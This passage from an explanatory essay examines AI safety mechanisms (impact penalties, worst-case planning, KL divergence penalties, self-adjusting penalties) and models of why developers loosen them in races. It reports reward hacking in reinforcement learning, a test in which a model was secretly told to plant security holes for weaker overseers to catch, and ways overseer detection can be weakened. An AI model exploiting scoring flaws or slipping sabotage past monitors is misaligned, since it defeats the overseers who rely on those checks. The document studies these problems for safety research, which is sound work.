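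So the procedure is safe only if the operator tests each setting in a place where harm can be undone, checks for side effects as well as finished work, and stops at the first useful setting. Stopping is difficult when the agent has more than one job. Suppose the next job is to install a machine that greatly increases what the agent can do, with a reward of 1 and a penalty of 8. The agent refuses until *λ* falls below 0.125. If the operator leaves *λ* that low, the agent also goes back to breaking vases on deliveries.

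Operators can also easily neglect to check for harm. Turner and colleagues subtracted 2 points from a run's score if the agent caused the side effect, but an operator who counts only finished jobs would keep lowering *λ*, for the same reason that a quantilizer's owner would keep lowering *q*.

A designer can also have a good reason to lower *λ*, the weight on the impact penalty. Turner and colleagues loosely interpret *λ* as the designer's belief about how wrong the stated goal might be, so correcting the goal can justify a lower value. Without such a correction, the agent receives the same penalty for the same action on its thousandth day as on its first. An outsider who sees only the new value can't tell whether the designer has corrected the goal or merely wants more work done.

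### Planning for the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that becomes less restricted as it learns. It considers many world-models, which are complete hypotheses about how its actions lead to observations and rewards, and updates their probabilities as evidence comes in. To make a decision, it takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds *β*. It then chooses the plan whose expected reward is highest in whichever of those models is worst for that plan:

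π = argmax over plans of (min over the models kept of *V*(plan, model))

*V* is the expected reward, with later rewards counting for less. A higher *β* is stricter because it includes less likely models. Suppose a familiar plan earns 0.5 under every model, and a new plan earns the amounts below.

| Model | Probability | Reward from the new plan |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.9 |
| B | 7% | 0.6 |
| C | 3% | 0 |

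At *β* = 0.8 the agent considers only model A and chooses the new plan. At *β* = 0.95 it adds model B, and the new plan still scores higher, 0.6 to 0.5. At *β* = 0.99 it has to include model C, where the new plan scores 0, so it chooses the familiar plan.

An agent this cautious might never learn anything new, so it has a mentor, such as a person, who can choose an action for it. To estimate how well the mentor would do, the agent considers models of the world and of the mentor, and picks one model of each at random according to their current probabilities. It asks for help if the estimate exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is zero.

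Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of the agent asking for help tends to zero, while the value of its own plan becomes at least as high as the mentor's. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin, even though heads always earns 1 and tails always earns a half, and the agent comes to choose heads more than half the time. Cohen and Hutter argue more informally that a 99% pessimistic agent would exploit any pattern that is at least 99% likely to be real, and that people often miss such patterns.

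Their main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event, the agent can consider a model that matches the true world until the event occurs and predicts zero reward for ever afterwards. Evidence can't count against this model while the event has not happened. If *β* is high enough, the model stays in the set, so causing the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then does something else or asks its mentor. With probability at least

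1 − (1 − *β*)/*m*,

the agent never causes the event for the first time unless the mentor chooses the action. Here *m* is the probability that the agent initially gives to the model predicting ruin. The designers don't have to describe the event or even know that it is a danger.

The drawback is that *β* must be very close to 1. If *m* is one in a million, *β* = 0.99 gives no guarantee, and a 99% guarantee requires *β* = 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter point out that a long initial period under the mentor's control could help, because it would concentrate the agent's beliefs on models close to the truth. The theorem also assumes that the true world is among the models the agent considers.

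An owner would be most tempted to lower *β* early on, when the agent often asks for help. Cohen and Hutter prove only what happens in the limit, so nobody could tell the owner how long this period would last. Lowering *β* later would save few requests, but the owner would still have a reason to do it. The theorem applies to breakthroughs as well as disasters, so a strict setting may also prevent the agent from being the first to do something valuable.

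Nobody can yet run this agent on a complex problem. Calculating the probabilities and worst cases is intractable unless the set of models is very simple, and any practical version would need approximations that might not keep the guarantees.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Developers already use a simpler form of caution when they train language models by reinforcement learning. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, and the developer penalises the new policy π for diverging from a reference policy ρ, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The training objective is

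expected reward − *w* × KL(π‖ρ), where KL(π‖ρ) = Σ π(*a*) × ln(π(*a*)/ρ(*a*)).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measured here in nats. It is zero when the two policies are identical and infinite if the new policy ever does something the reference never would. If the reference gives an answer once in a thousand times, a policy that always gives that answer has a divergence of ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. This is also the largest divergence a quantilizer can reach at *q* = 0.001. The weight *w* sets how strongly divergence is penalised. Papers often call it β, as in *Logic-RL* (2025), which applies the penalty to every token (a word or part of a word).

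A small change to *w* can have a large effect. The best policy under this objective multiplies the reference probability of each answer by *e* to the power of reward/*w*, then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose one answer in a thousand exploits a flaw in the scoring and earns 1, and the others earn 0.

| *w* | How often the best policy gives the flawed answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% |
| 0.2 | 13% |
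| 0.1 | 96% |

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) had this kind of problem when they trained a model for *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*. Once the model found a strategy with a high enough reward, the fixed penalty no longer mattered, and a penalty large enough to prevent this also stopped the model from learning anything. So they switched to a fixed budget of divergence for each conversation.

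This limit holds the model back more as training continues, because the reference stays fixed while the model learns to do things the reference rarely did. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that model, describes a Skywork-OR1 test in which the penalty kept the model so close to its reference that its score on competition mathematics levelled off. *CARE-RFT* (2026) reports that the penalty preserved the model's factual accuracy and kept its confidence in line with its accuracy, but gave smaller gains in mathematics than training without it. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) points out that the penalty also uses memory and computing, since the developer has to keep a copy of the reference model running.

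Many developers have responded by removing the penalty. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all cutting-edge language models had one. Of the eight projects the 2025 survey discusses on this point, five trained without the penalty and a sixth found that it might not be essential. Only Light-R1 and Logic-RL kept it, and both still improved substantially. These projects are not a random sample, and they published their methods, which the largest companies often do not.

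The developers had a reasonable argument. *DAPO* (2025), one of the five, calls the penalty unnecessary for training long chains of reasoning, where the model is supposed to move far from its starting point. It also replaces the learned reward model, a common source of exploitable errors, with a rule that checks the final answer. When the score is the actual goal, there is less for the penalty to prevent. But simple rules can still have loopholes. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) describes a model that earned its reward for correct formatting while leaving its reasoning section empty. When the developers added a reward for length, some answers repeated the empty section.

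Some developers benefit from keeping the penalty. That same project found that training easily collapsed without it. In *SpatialThinker* (2025), which trains a model to reason about space in images, a penalty weight of 0.01 gave the best overall results, and removing the penalty noticeably lowered performance. *APO* (2025) found that models trained without the penalty did better on reasoning tasks but worse on general tests.

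But the weight that suits a developer may be too low to provide much safety. In the visual-spatial project, a weight of only 0.0001 was enough to prevent collapse. Even at 0.01, the formula above would let a reward difference of 1 multiply the odds of an answer by *e*¹⁰⁰, a number with 44 digits. Real training stops long before that point, so the weight does steady the process, but it would do little to stop a capable model from exploiting a flaw it had found.

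### When the trusted policy is a learned copy

A strict penalty can also fail because it usually measures divergence from a model trained to predict what people do, rather than from the people themselves. Suppose a careful person never takes a certain action, but a model of that person gives it a 1% chance. An agent that takes the action 1% of the time may have zero divergence from the model even though its divergence from the person is infinite.

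Cohen and colleagues show that an ideal imitator makes this problem worse in new situations. One hypothesis about the trusted people is that they will behave normally until some event occurs, and then do whatever earns the most reward. If the event has never happened, the training data contain no evidence against this hypothesis, so a careful learner has to give it some probability. An agent can then wait for the event and do whatever earns the most reward, because the imitator predicts that the trusted people might do the same. A similar untestable hypothesis keeps the agent safe in Cohen and Hutter's design, where the agent plans for the worst.

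Their theorem puts an upper limit on how much divergence this takes. Once the event happens, some policy earns nearly the highest possible reward with a total divergence that depends on how long a computer program must be to describe the goal, the event and the reward aimed for. If the goal and the event are simple, the divergence is low. More training data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have not yet happened, and that number falls extremely slowly.

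Nobody can build the idealised imitator in this proof, so Cohen and colleagues also tested a real language model, Mixtral. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. It learned to say almost nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence from the original model came early in the conversation, and staying silent added little after that. Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, rated the original model's teaching above the agent's in 85% of comparisons when the agent was allowed 10 nats of divergence, and in 89% when it was allowed 20.

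A budget of 10 nats would allow behaviour found in about one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers keep ignoring an unhappy student in even that many real conversations, so the agent had probably moved further from real people than from the model of them. The experiment supports the claim that agents can amplify simple behaviour the imitator has not ruled out while using little of their budget. It does not test whether they would do so to escape human control.

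Their remedy is a pessimistic imitator. For each action, it uses the lowest probability given by any of its plausible models of the trusted person.

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Average | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the question | 70% | 60% | 65% | 60% |
| Ask for details | 30% | 20% | 25% | 20% |
| Say nothing | 0% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Ask a human for help | | | | 20% |

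An ordinary imitator that gives the two models equal weight assigns silence a 10% probability, which the agent can amplify. The pessimistic imitator assigns silence zero probability and uses the remaining 20% to ask for help. As long as the true description of the person is among the plausible models, requiring the agent to stay close to this imitator is at least as strict as requiring it to stay close to the person.

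This imitator needs a human overseer to remain available to answer its requests for help, so its owner is tempted to let it guess instead. An earlier theorem shows that the cubes of its probabilities of asking for help have a finite sum over all time. Requests must therefore become rare, but their number can keep growing. If the probability at step *t* were 1/√*t*, which the theorem allows, the agent would ask about 200 times in its first 10,000 steps and about 2,000 times in its first million. Like the pessimistic agent, this imitator is intractable as defined, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it.

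### Caution that adjusts itself

The trial-and-error search for a good *λ* can be automatic. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt attainable utility preservation to agents based on language models. Several weaker models, the overseers, score each action the agent might take. The penalty is the total difference between their scores for that action and their scores for a safe default action. The agent maximises its own estimate of usefulness minus *λ* times the penalty, and *λ* changes after every step:

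*λ*(*t*+1) = *λ*(*t*) + *η* × (loss − *α*)

The loss is 1 if the action was harmful and 0 if not, *α* is the rate of harm the operator will accept, and *η* sets the size of the adjustments. If *α* = 0.1 and *η* = 0.3, each safe step lowers *λ* by 0.03 and each harmful step raises it by 0.27. Suppose a programming agent always has two options. A thorough fix has a usefulness of 1 and a penalty of 2, but contains a security hole. A minimal fix is safe, with a usefulness of 0.1 and no penalty. The agent chooses the thorough fix whenever 1 − 2*λ* is more than 0.1, or equivalently when *λ* is below 0.45.

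| Task | *λ* | Choice | Loss | Next *λ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | Minimal | 0 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.47 | Minimal | 0 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.44 | Thorough | 1 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.71 | Minimal | 0 | 0.68 |

The agent stays cautious until *λ* falls back to 0.44 on task 13, when it does harm again. It therefore does harm on one task in ten, which is exactly the target. The rule never stops the agent from choosing the bad option permanently, because it loosens after each run of safe steps.

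Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss can exceed *α* by at most an amount inversely proportional to the number of steps, even if the situations are chosen to be as difficult as possible. They tested the rule on 300 real software problems. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote three fixes for each problem. For half of the most thorough fixes, it was secretly told to insert a security hole. Ten overseers, all running the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, judged each fix after seeing only four random files from the project.

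| Target *α* | Fixes with a planted hole | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the minimal fix | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| 15% | 14.0% | 16.7% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No limit | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The rule also stayed close to its targets in two text-based games where players can lie, steal or hurt people. With a target of 10%, the violation rates were 10.9% and 8.2%, compared with 21.5% and 30.0% without a limit. In a gridworld with changing seasons, the rule earned a reward of 70, compared with 62 for a fixed *λ* at almost the same rate of harm, because it became less strict when there was less to damage. Automatic adjustment therefore gives up somewhat less reward for a given level of safety.

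An operator now has little reason to adjust *λ* by hand, because if they lower it, harm becomes more frequent and the rule raises it again. They may instead be tempted to raise the target, *α*. At a target of 5%, the programming agent solved 14.3% of problems, only 2.3 percentage points more than with the always-minimal fix. Raising the target to 25% gained another 5.4 points, and having no limit gained 17 points over the always-minimal fix. How tempting this is depends on the task. In one of the games, the agent did as well with a target of 15% as with no limit, while in the other it earned about a fifth less reward.

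A target at least makes it easier to recognise when a developer has loosened the limit. Few outsiders could interpret a change in *λ* from 0.5 to 0.3, but a company that raises *α* from 5% to 25% is accepting five times as much harm.

The operator can also loosen the limit without changing *α* by detecting fewer harmful actions, because the rule responds only to the losses reported to it. If reviewers find half of the harmful actions, a 5% target allows an actual rate of about 10%, and if they stop looking, *λ* drifts down until the agent ignores its overseers. Overman and Bayati show that random errors in reporting average out, but a consistent bias does not. They also warn that the method suits frequent, measurable harms better than extremely rare catastrophes, because *λ* rises only after something has gone wrong.

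### Which designs most invite removal

| Design | Cost at the strict end | Risk at the loose end | Cost over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact penalty | The agent does nothing | Side effects return | Constant unless the goal improves |
| Worst-case planning | Frequent requests for help and little that is new | The agent trusts its most likely model | Requests tend to zero |
| Divergence penalty | The model barely improves on its reference | The model exploits errors in the reward | Grows as the model learns |
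| Self-adjusting penalty | The agent always takes the default action | Harm at the unrestricted rate | *λ* adapts, but a strict *α* keeps its cost |

Developers are probably most tempted to remove the divergence penalty. Removing it saves computation and improves reasoning results on tests that developers publish, and several developers have already done it. It is also the only one of the four in wide use, so we can't infer from its record that developers would be more likely to keep the others.

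A fixed impact penalty comes next, because every job the agent refuses gives its operator another reason to lower *λ*. The self-adjusting version reduces that pressure by relaxing when conditions are safe, but an owner who wants much more work from the agent still has to accept more harm.

Of these approaches, worst-case planning is the most likely to be kept if its owner can get through the early period, because the benefit of removing it shrinks as the agent's requests for help become rare. An owner in a hurry might never get that far, and could choose a less cautious system from the start.

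## Why a developer would loosen a limit, alone and in a race

A developer that loosens a limit usually gets most of the benefit of the extra work the system does but suffers only part of any extra harm. It can therefore choose a setting that leaves everyone else worse off, even if it has no rivals and knows exactly how dangerous the system is. In most models of competition, having rivals gives it further reasons to do so, although in some, fear of a shared disaster makes rivals slow down together.

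### A developer who bears part of the harm

Suppose a developer with no competitors runs a quantilizer. It receives the whole gain from the agent's work and bears a share *s* of any harm, while the rest falls on other people. As before, the values of the trusted source's actions follow a bell curve, *G* is the average value of the top fraction *q*, and expected harm can be as high as *k*/*q*. A developer who plans for that worst case chooses the *q* that maximises

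*G* − *s* × *k*/*q*.

Let *z* be the threshold, meaning the value an action needs to get into the top fraction. When the developer lowers *q* slightly, it discards actions worth only *z* from a group that averages *G*, so the average rises at a rate of (*G* − *z*)/*q*. The developer's share of the harm rises at a rate of *s* × *k*/*q*². The best setting is where these rates are equal, which gives

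*s* × *k* = *q*(*G* − *z*).

The right-hand side shrinks as *q* shrinks, so a developer who bears less of the harm chooses a looser setting. The table shows this for *k* = 0.0473, where *k*, like *G*, is measured in standard deviations of the source's actions.

| Share of harm the developer bears | *q* it chooses | Worst-case net value to the developer | Worst-case net value to society |
|---|---|---|---|
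| 100% | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 7% | 0.01 | 2.3 | −2.1 |
| 0.6% | 0.001 | 3.1 | −44 |

A developer who bears all the harm makes the choice that is best for society, but one who bears 7% of it gains 0.6 by moving from *q* = 0.1 to *q* = 0.01, while society as a whole loses 3.4. The loss is this large because the permitted harm rises tenfold at each step.

Shares this small are plausible for large accidents. A company can seldom pay for more damage than it is worth, so one worth $7 billion that causes $100 billion of damage bears at most 7% of it. The developer's decision depends on its share of the harm relative to its share of the gain. If customers received half the gain, a developer bearing 7% of the harm would act like one that receives all the gain and bears 14% of the harm.

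Only the product of *s* and *k* appears in the formula, so a developer who bears all the harm but thinks *k* is a fourteenth of its true value also chooses *q* = 0.01. An outsider who sees that setting can't tell whether the developer is ignoring other people's losses or underestimating the danger. Making the developer pay for damage would correct for ignoring others' losses, but correcting an underestimate requires better evidence about the system.

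The formula also assumes that the developer plans for the worst case. A developer that believes harm is unrelated to how well an action scores has no reason to stop lowering *q*, even if it would pay for all the harm.

### A race between teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winning team's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster.

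A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the other teams. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. When nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, the calculation is short. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *e* times the safety level. But with *n* teams it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster. The gain and the cost balance when

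safety level = *μ*/(*e* × *n*),

or at full safety if that figure is above 1. The table gives the resulting chance of disaster for *μ* = 2, along with the results when each team knows only its own capability and when all capabilities are public.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
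| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger. A team with four equal rivals would win only a fifth of the time, so cutting safety rarely ruins a win it would have had without the cut. Hostility between teams also raises the risk because it makes losing worse.

When all capabilities are public, the leader can be only as safe as its lead permits, because if it were any safer, the runner-up could profitably cut its own safety and overtake. The leader's safety level equals its lead divided by *e*, the enmity between teams. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a leader that is 0.3 ahead accepts a 70% chance of disaster. Teams that don't know how close the race is can't cut their safety in response.

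There are exceptions. With two teams, *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 1, the risk is 56% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when all capabilities are public. Adding teams can also lower the risk when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. At *μ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one.

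*μ* determines how much a team can gain by skimping on safety, so it plays much the same role as the alignment tax. When *μ* is large, differences in skill decide the race and caution is only a small disadvantage. With five teams that know nothing and have full enmity, the risk falls from 60% at *μ* = 2 to zero at *μ* = 5. Making a safety measure less of a disadvantage could therefore prevent a race to remove it, even if the teams' motives stayed the same.

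### Racing for a prize while sharing the risk

Teams in that model choose a safety level once. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) instead models how fast three companies progress from AI that can automate the engineering of new models to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Development speed is different from a capability limit, but a company loses ground in the same kind of race if a limit slows its research or delays a release.

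Each company chooses how much of its computing to spend on making its AI more capable. A catastrophe at any of the three destroys the future profits of them all. The companies also compete for a commercial prize, which an earlier finisher is more likely to win. Gan asks how much a month of delay must reduce the risk before a company accepts it, and finds that the answer for a racing company is

*N* × *r* + *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π*.

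*N* is the number of companies and *r* is the monthly discount rate, which reflects a preference for earlier profits. *κ* measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of everything at stake. With *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25%, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5, the required reduction in cumulative risk is about 8.3% a month. If a common rule set one pace for all three companies, the required reduction would be only 0.25% a month.

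Two things make up the difference. A company counts only its own losses from a catastrophe, which are a third of what the three companies would lose together. This is equivalent to a share *s* of one third, if the public's losses are left out, and adds 0.5 percentage points. The chance of taking the prize from a rival adds the other 7.5 points. Under a common rule, no company gets ahead, so speed no longer affects who wins.

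| | Computing spent on capability research | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Racing, but speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| A common rule that maximises joint profits | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The top row is an assumption, not a forecast. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose *κ* so that racing companies would spend half their computing on research. The main result is how much more slowly the same companies would go under a common rule. If the racing risk is 25% instead, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, and the prize's share of the gap, averaged over two ways of calculating it, falls from 65% to 44%.

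A single cautious company achieves little in this model. If one of the three slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals reduce the share of computing they use for research only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, and this drop is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three.

Better safety research also makes the companies race harder. If safety research became 25% more productive and they kept to their old pace, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But each month of delay would then prevent less harm, so they would raise research to 61% of their computing, and the risk would fall only to 66%. An effective limit could similarly make a developer feel safe enough to loosen something else.

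Gan also finds that companies would slow to the common pace if they all published their capability findings at once, since none could then get ahead. In practice, companies publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. The catastrophe in Gan's model is loss of control over AI, so the result does not include the harm people might do with published AI models whose safeguards they have removed.

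### When rivals slow down unaided

In Gan's model, each company chooses one research share and keeps it for the whole period. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which Gan cites, lets two firms change speed at any moment and respond to each other. Safety knowledge advances steadily, but more slowly than a racing firm's AI. Whenever the more advanced firm's AI is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Until a disaster happens, a firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does.

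If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, they can advance no faster than safety knowledge does without an agreement, and permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. At intermediate levels, either pattern can persist. Both firms would be better off holding to the slower pace, but neither can bring that about alone. In one example, a leader slows down until its rival catches up, but the rival then keeps racing. The leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 from racing immediately.

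Whether firms pace themselves also depends on how soon they learn of each other's progress. If they learn of it only through product releases, a firm can secretly start racing and build a lead before its rival reacts. If safety knowledge advances at half of racing speed and releases come six months after development, that lead equals three months of racing. At intermediate risk, firms keep pacing themselves only if the lag between development and release is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest that firms could benefit from letting outside evaluators report on their unreleased models.

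This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who find that information usually raises the risk. In their model, teams choose only once, so a team that knows a rival's strength can use that knowledge only to decide how much safety to give up. Firms that can respond later can use the same knowledge to deter a rival from speeding up, because the rival expects to be punished. AI companies are closer to the second case, since they release models every few months and can change their plans in between.

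The two 2026 models also differ on safety research. In Gan's model, more productive safety research speeds up the race, while in Fudenberg and Koh's, faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh's firms pace themselves by moving at the speed of safety knowledge, so they give up less growth by pacing when safety research is faster. Gan's companies have no such limit to follow. The effect of safety research on a race might therefore depend on whether there is a clear, generally accepted measure of what is currently safe.

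### A race played for money

These models assume that developers calculate well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports a test of how people behave in such a race. Its main analysis covers 338 participants recruited online. They played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round they chose safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

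The player with the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that players would choose safe development more often at a maximum of 90% than at 60%, and that players' general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players in both groups chose unsafe development 56% of the time. Players in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose it 64% of the time.

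The design of the game may explain part of this. In a game of nine rounds, the average length, a player who stays safe against a safe rival ties and earns 59 points. A single unsafe move would win the whole prize. Even when the maximum risk was 90%, that move would carry only a 10% chance of a setback, so the player could expect to earn 99 points. At every risk level, a player could expect to earn more by being slightly less safe than a safe rival.

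Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they had not predicted. The clearest was that players tended to follow their opponents. In a simple analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were more than twice as high after the opponent had made one. In a model that allowed some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout, the effect was smaller and just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs in which both players were inclined to take risks.

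The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had been safe, those further behind were more likely to switch to unsafe development, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). After a player's own unsafe move, however, players who were ahead were estimated to be more likely to be unsafe again.

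Even the comparison of risk levels is flawed, because the researchers tested the three groups at different times, and South Africans made up 69% of the 10%-risk group but only 23% of the 60%-risk group. The differences between risk levels were no longer significant once the analysis controlled for nationality and other characteristics.

A game like this can show whether people respond to certain incentives at all. Many of these players accepted a risk to get ahead, although they would have borne the whole loss themselves (*s* = 1). The game can't show that competition caused their choices, because every player had a rival. It is also weak evidence of how often companies would do the same. A company decides over months, through managers, lawyers and safety staff. It can talk to its rivals, and it has a reputation and far more than £5 to lose. Some of these differences would make a company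 more careful than the players, but a company can also pass most of the harm to other people, which the players could not.

### Spending a safety budget

A developer might keep some limits and drop others, so it also matters how it chooses among them. In Redwood Research's safety-usefulness model, a developer will give up only a certain amount of usefulness for safety, and it picks the measures that reduce risk most for the usefulness lost. Outsiders who want more safety can either invent measures that sacrifice less usefulness or persuade the developer to give up more.

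Redwood Research gives two reasons why a developer's budget might be limited. A "rushed reasonable developer" shares the values and beliefs of people who worry about safety but has to keep developing, perhaps because a competitor is a year behind and it would be disastrous if that competitor took the lead. In the terms of the earlier race model, this developer's enmity comes from concern for the public. It may loosen a limit it believes in, and would probably tighten it again if its lead grew. The second kind of developer cares less about the risks but makes concessions to people who can pressure it, such as employees who threaten to leave.

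The budget is still well spent in the second case if the employees understand the risks and choose which concessions to ask for. But when the pressure comes from people with other beliefs or priorities, as Redwood Research warns, the developer buys whatever satisfies them. Suppose a company could adopt any of these measures:

| Measure | Usefulness lost | Risk removed | Approval from critics |
|---|---|---|---|
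| Monitoring its own AI agents | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| Using new models internally only after a delay | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Refusing a controversial topic | 5 | 1 | 9 |

A company that wants to reduce risk and can give up 10 points of usefulness adopts the first two measures, which remove 14 points of risk. A company that needs 9 points of approval only refuses the topic, which removes 1 point of risk. Persuading both companies to care more about their aims would make only the first much safer.

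Outside pressure may therefore preserve only the limits that people can see. Critics notice when a chatbot starts to answer questions it used to refuse, but few would know if a company checked fewer of its agents' actions. Redwood Research favours measures that outsiders can evaluate and that work even when the company is not sincerely trying to make them succeed. It doubts that a legal cap on the risk of an AI takeover would avoid the problem. It expects the real risks to be so high that regulators who believed in them would take much more drastic action, so a company that met the cap would probably have an inaccurate risk assessment.

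Competition can also push developers towards safety. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes Dario Amodei on how this happens in hiring. Amodei says that when new recruits tell him they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. thezvi likes the effect but suspects that some candidates name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Rivals would then be adopting practices that appeal to recruits, which may not be the ones that reduce risk most.

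### Whether self-interest is enough

Byrnes counted on developers' self-interest to keep many dials at the safe end, which is a serious objection to the more pessimistic models. A developer who would suffer from a disaster has a reason to keep some limit. In the quantilizer calculation, a developer who bears any share of the harm won't lower *q* all the way.

But a developer who would lose everything in a disaster can still bear only a tiny share of the harm. If a disaster killed everyone on Earth, the employees of a 5,000-person company would make up fewer than one in a million of the dead. They would fear the disaster as much as anyone, but if they counted only their own lives, they would accept far more risk than the rest of humanity would want them to. People who run AI companies presumably also care about others, and how much they care affects the setting they choose.

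Race models already include this kind of self-interest. In the 2013 model, every team gets nothing if a disaster happens, but two teams at full enmity still run a 42% risk of one when capabilities are public and *μ* = 2. Fudenberg and Koh offer a fairer test, because their firms can respond to each other and sometimes slow down without help. The important question is how high the risk must be before they slow down.

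Suppose that racing makes a firm's profits grow by 30% a year, that a racing rival reduces them by 20% a year, and that safety knowledge advances at half of racing speed. If both firms race instead of pacing themselves, each one's profits grow 5 percentage points a year faster. If a firm slows down while its rival keeps racing, it gives up 15 points. When the risk is the same however far the firms are ahead of safety knowledge, these two figures are the dividing lines:

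| Risk of disaster per year of racing | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | They race |
| 5% to 15% | They may race or pace themselves |
| Above 15% | They can pace themselves, and permanent racing is not an equilibrium |

A risk of just under 5% a year adds up to a chance of about 39% over ten years. Self-interested firms in this example would accept that risk and keep racing, though few other people would call it low. The firms in the model count only their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that the firms would pace themselves more readily if they also counted society's losses.

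Self-interest can also fail to restrain a developer when risks are higher. If the leading firm's capabilities are already far ahead of safety knowledge, waiting for that knowledge to catch up would mean a long period of lost growth and continued danger, so the firm keeps racing. The mutual restraint that Fudenberg and Koh describe therefore works best if it begins early.

Firms also act on their own estimates of the risk, and the most optimistic developer may set the pace. Suppose five developers each bear all the harm from their quantilizers but have to estimate *k*, with unbiased errors that are typically a factor of three. The lowest of the five estimates will usually be about 3.6 times too low. That developer would choose *q* = 0.03 instead of 0.1, which lowers the worst-case value to society from 1.3 to 0.8. This error does much less damage than a developer bearing only a small share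 of the harm would, but it affects even developers with good intentions.

People who build powerful AI may also be more optimistic than average to begin with. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he chose to work on AI partly because he believed developers' choices can change the size of the risk. Someone who thought those choices made little difference would have had less reason to enter the field.

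Company leaders' statements also suggest that fear of losing control is not enough. In September, Amodei (2026) warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom, and called for slower progress in AI capabilities. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed, and that Amodei's plan relied on outside evaluators and coordination between companies and between governments. Anthropic also warned investors in the filing for its share sale that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors, as Tech Trenches reports. Leaders might exaggerate the pressure to excuse their own speed, but these statements are what one would expect from firms in the middle range of risk, where each would prefer that everyone slowed down but would lose by slowing down alone.

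Self-interest also gives less protection to limits that have nothing to do with losing control. A developer can fully control a model that helps customers defraud strangers, and may earn money from every request. The harm from answering a dangerous question falls mostly on third parties, so unless the law, customers or public opinion penalize the developer for it, *s* is close to zero and refusing mainly loses the developer a sale.

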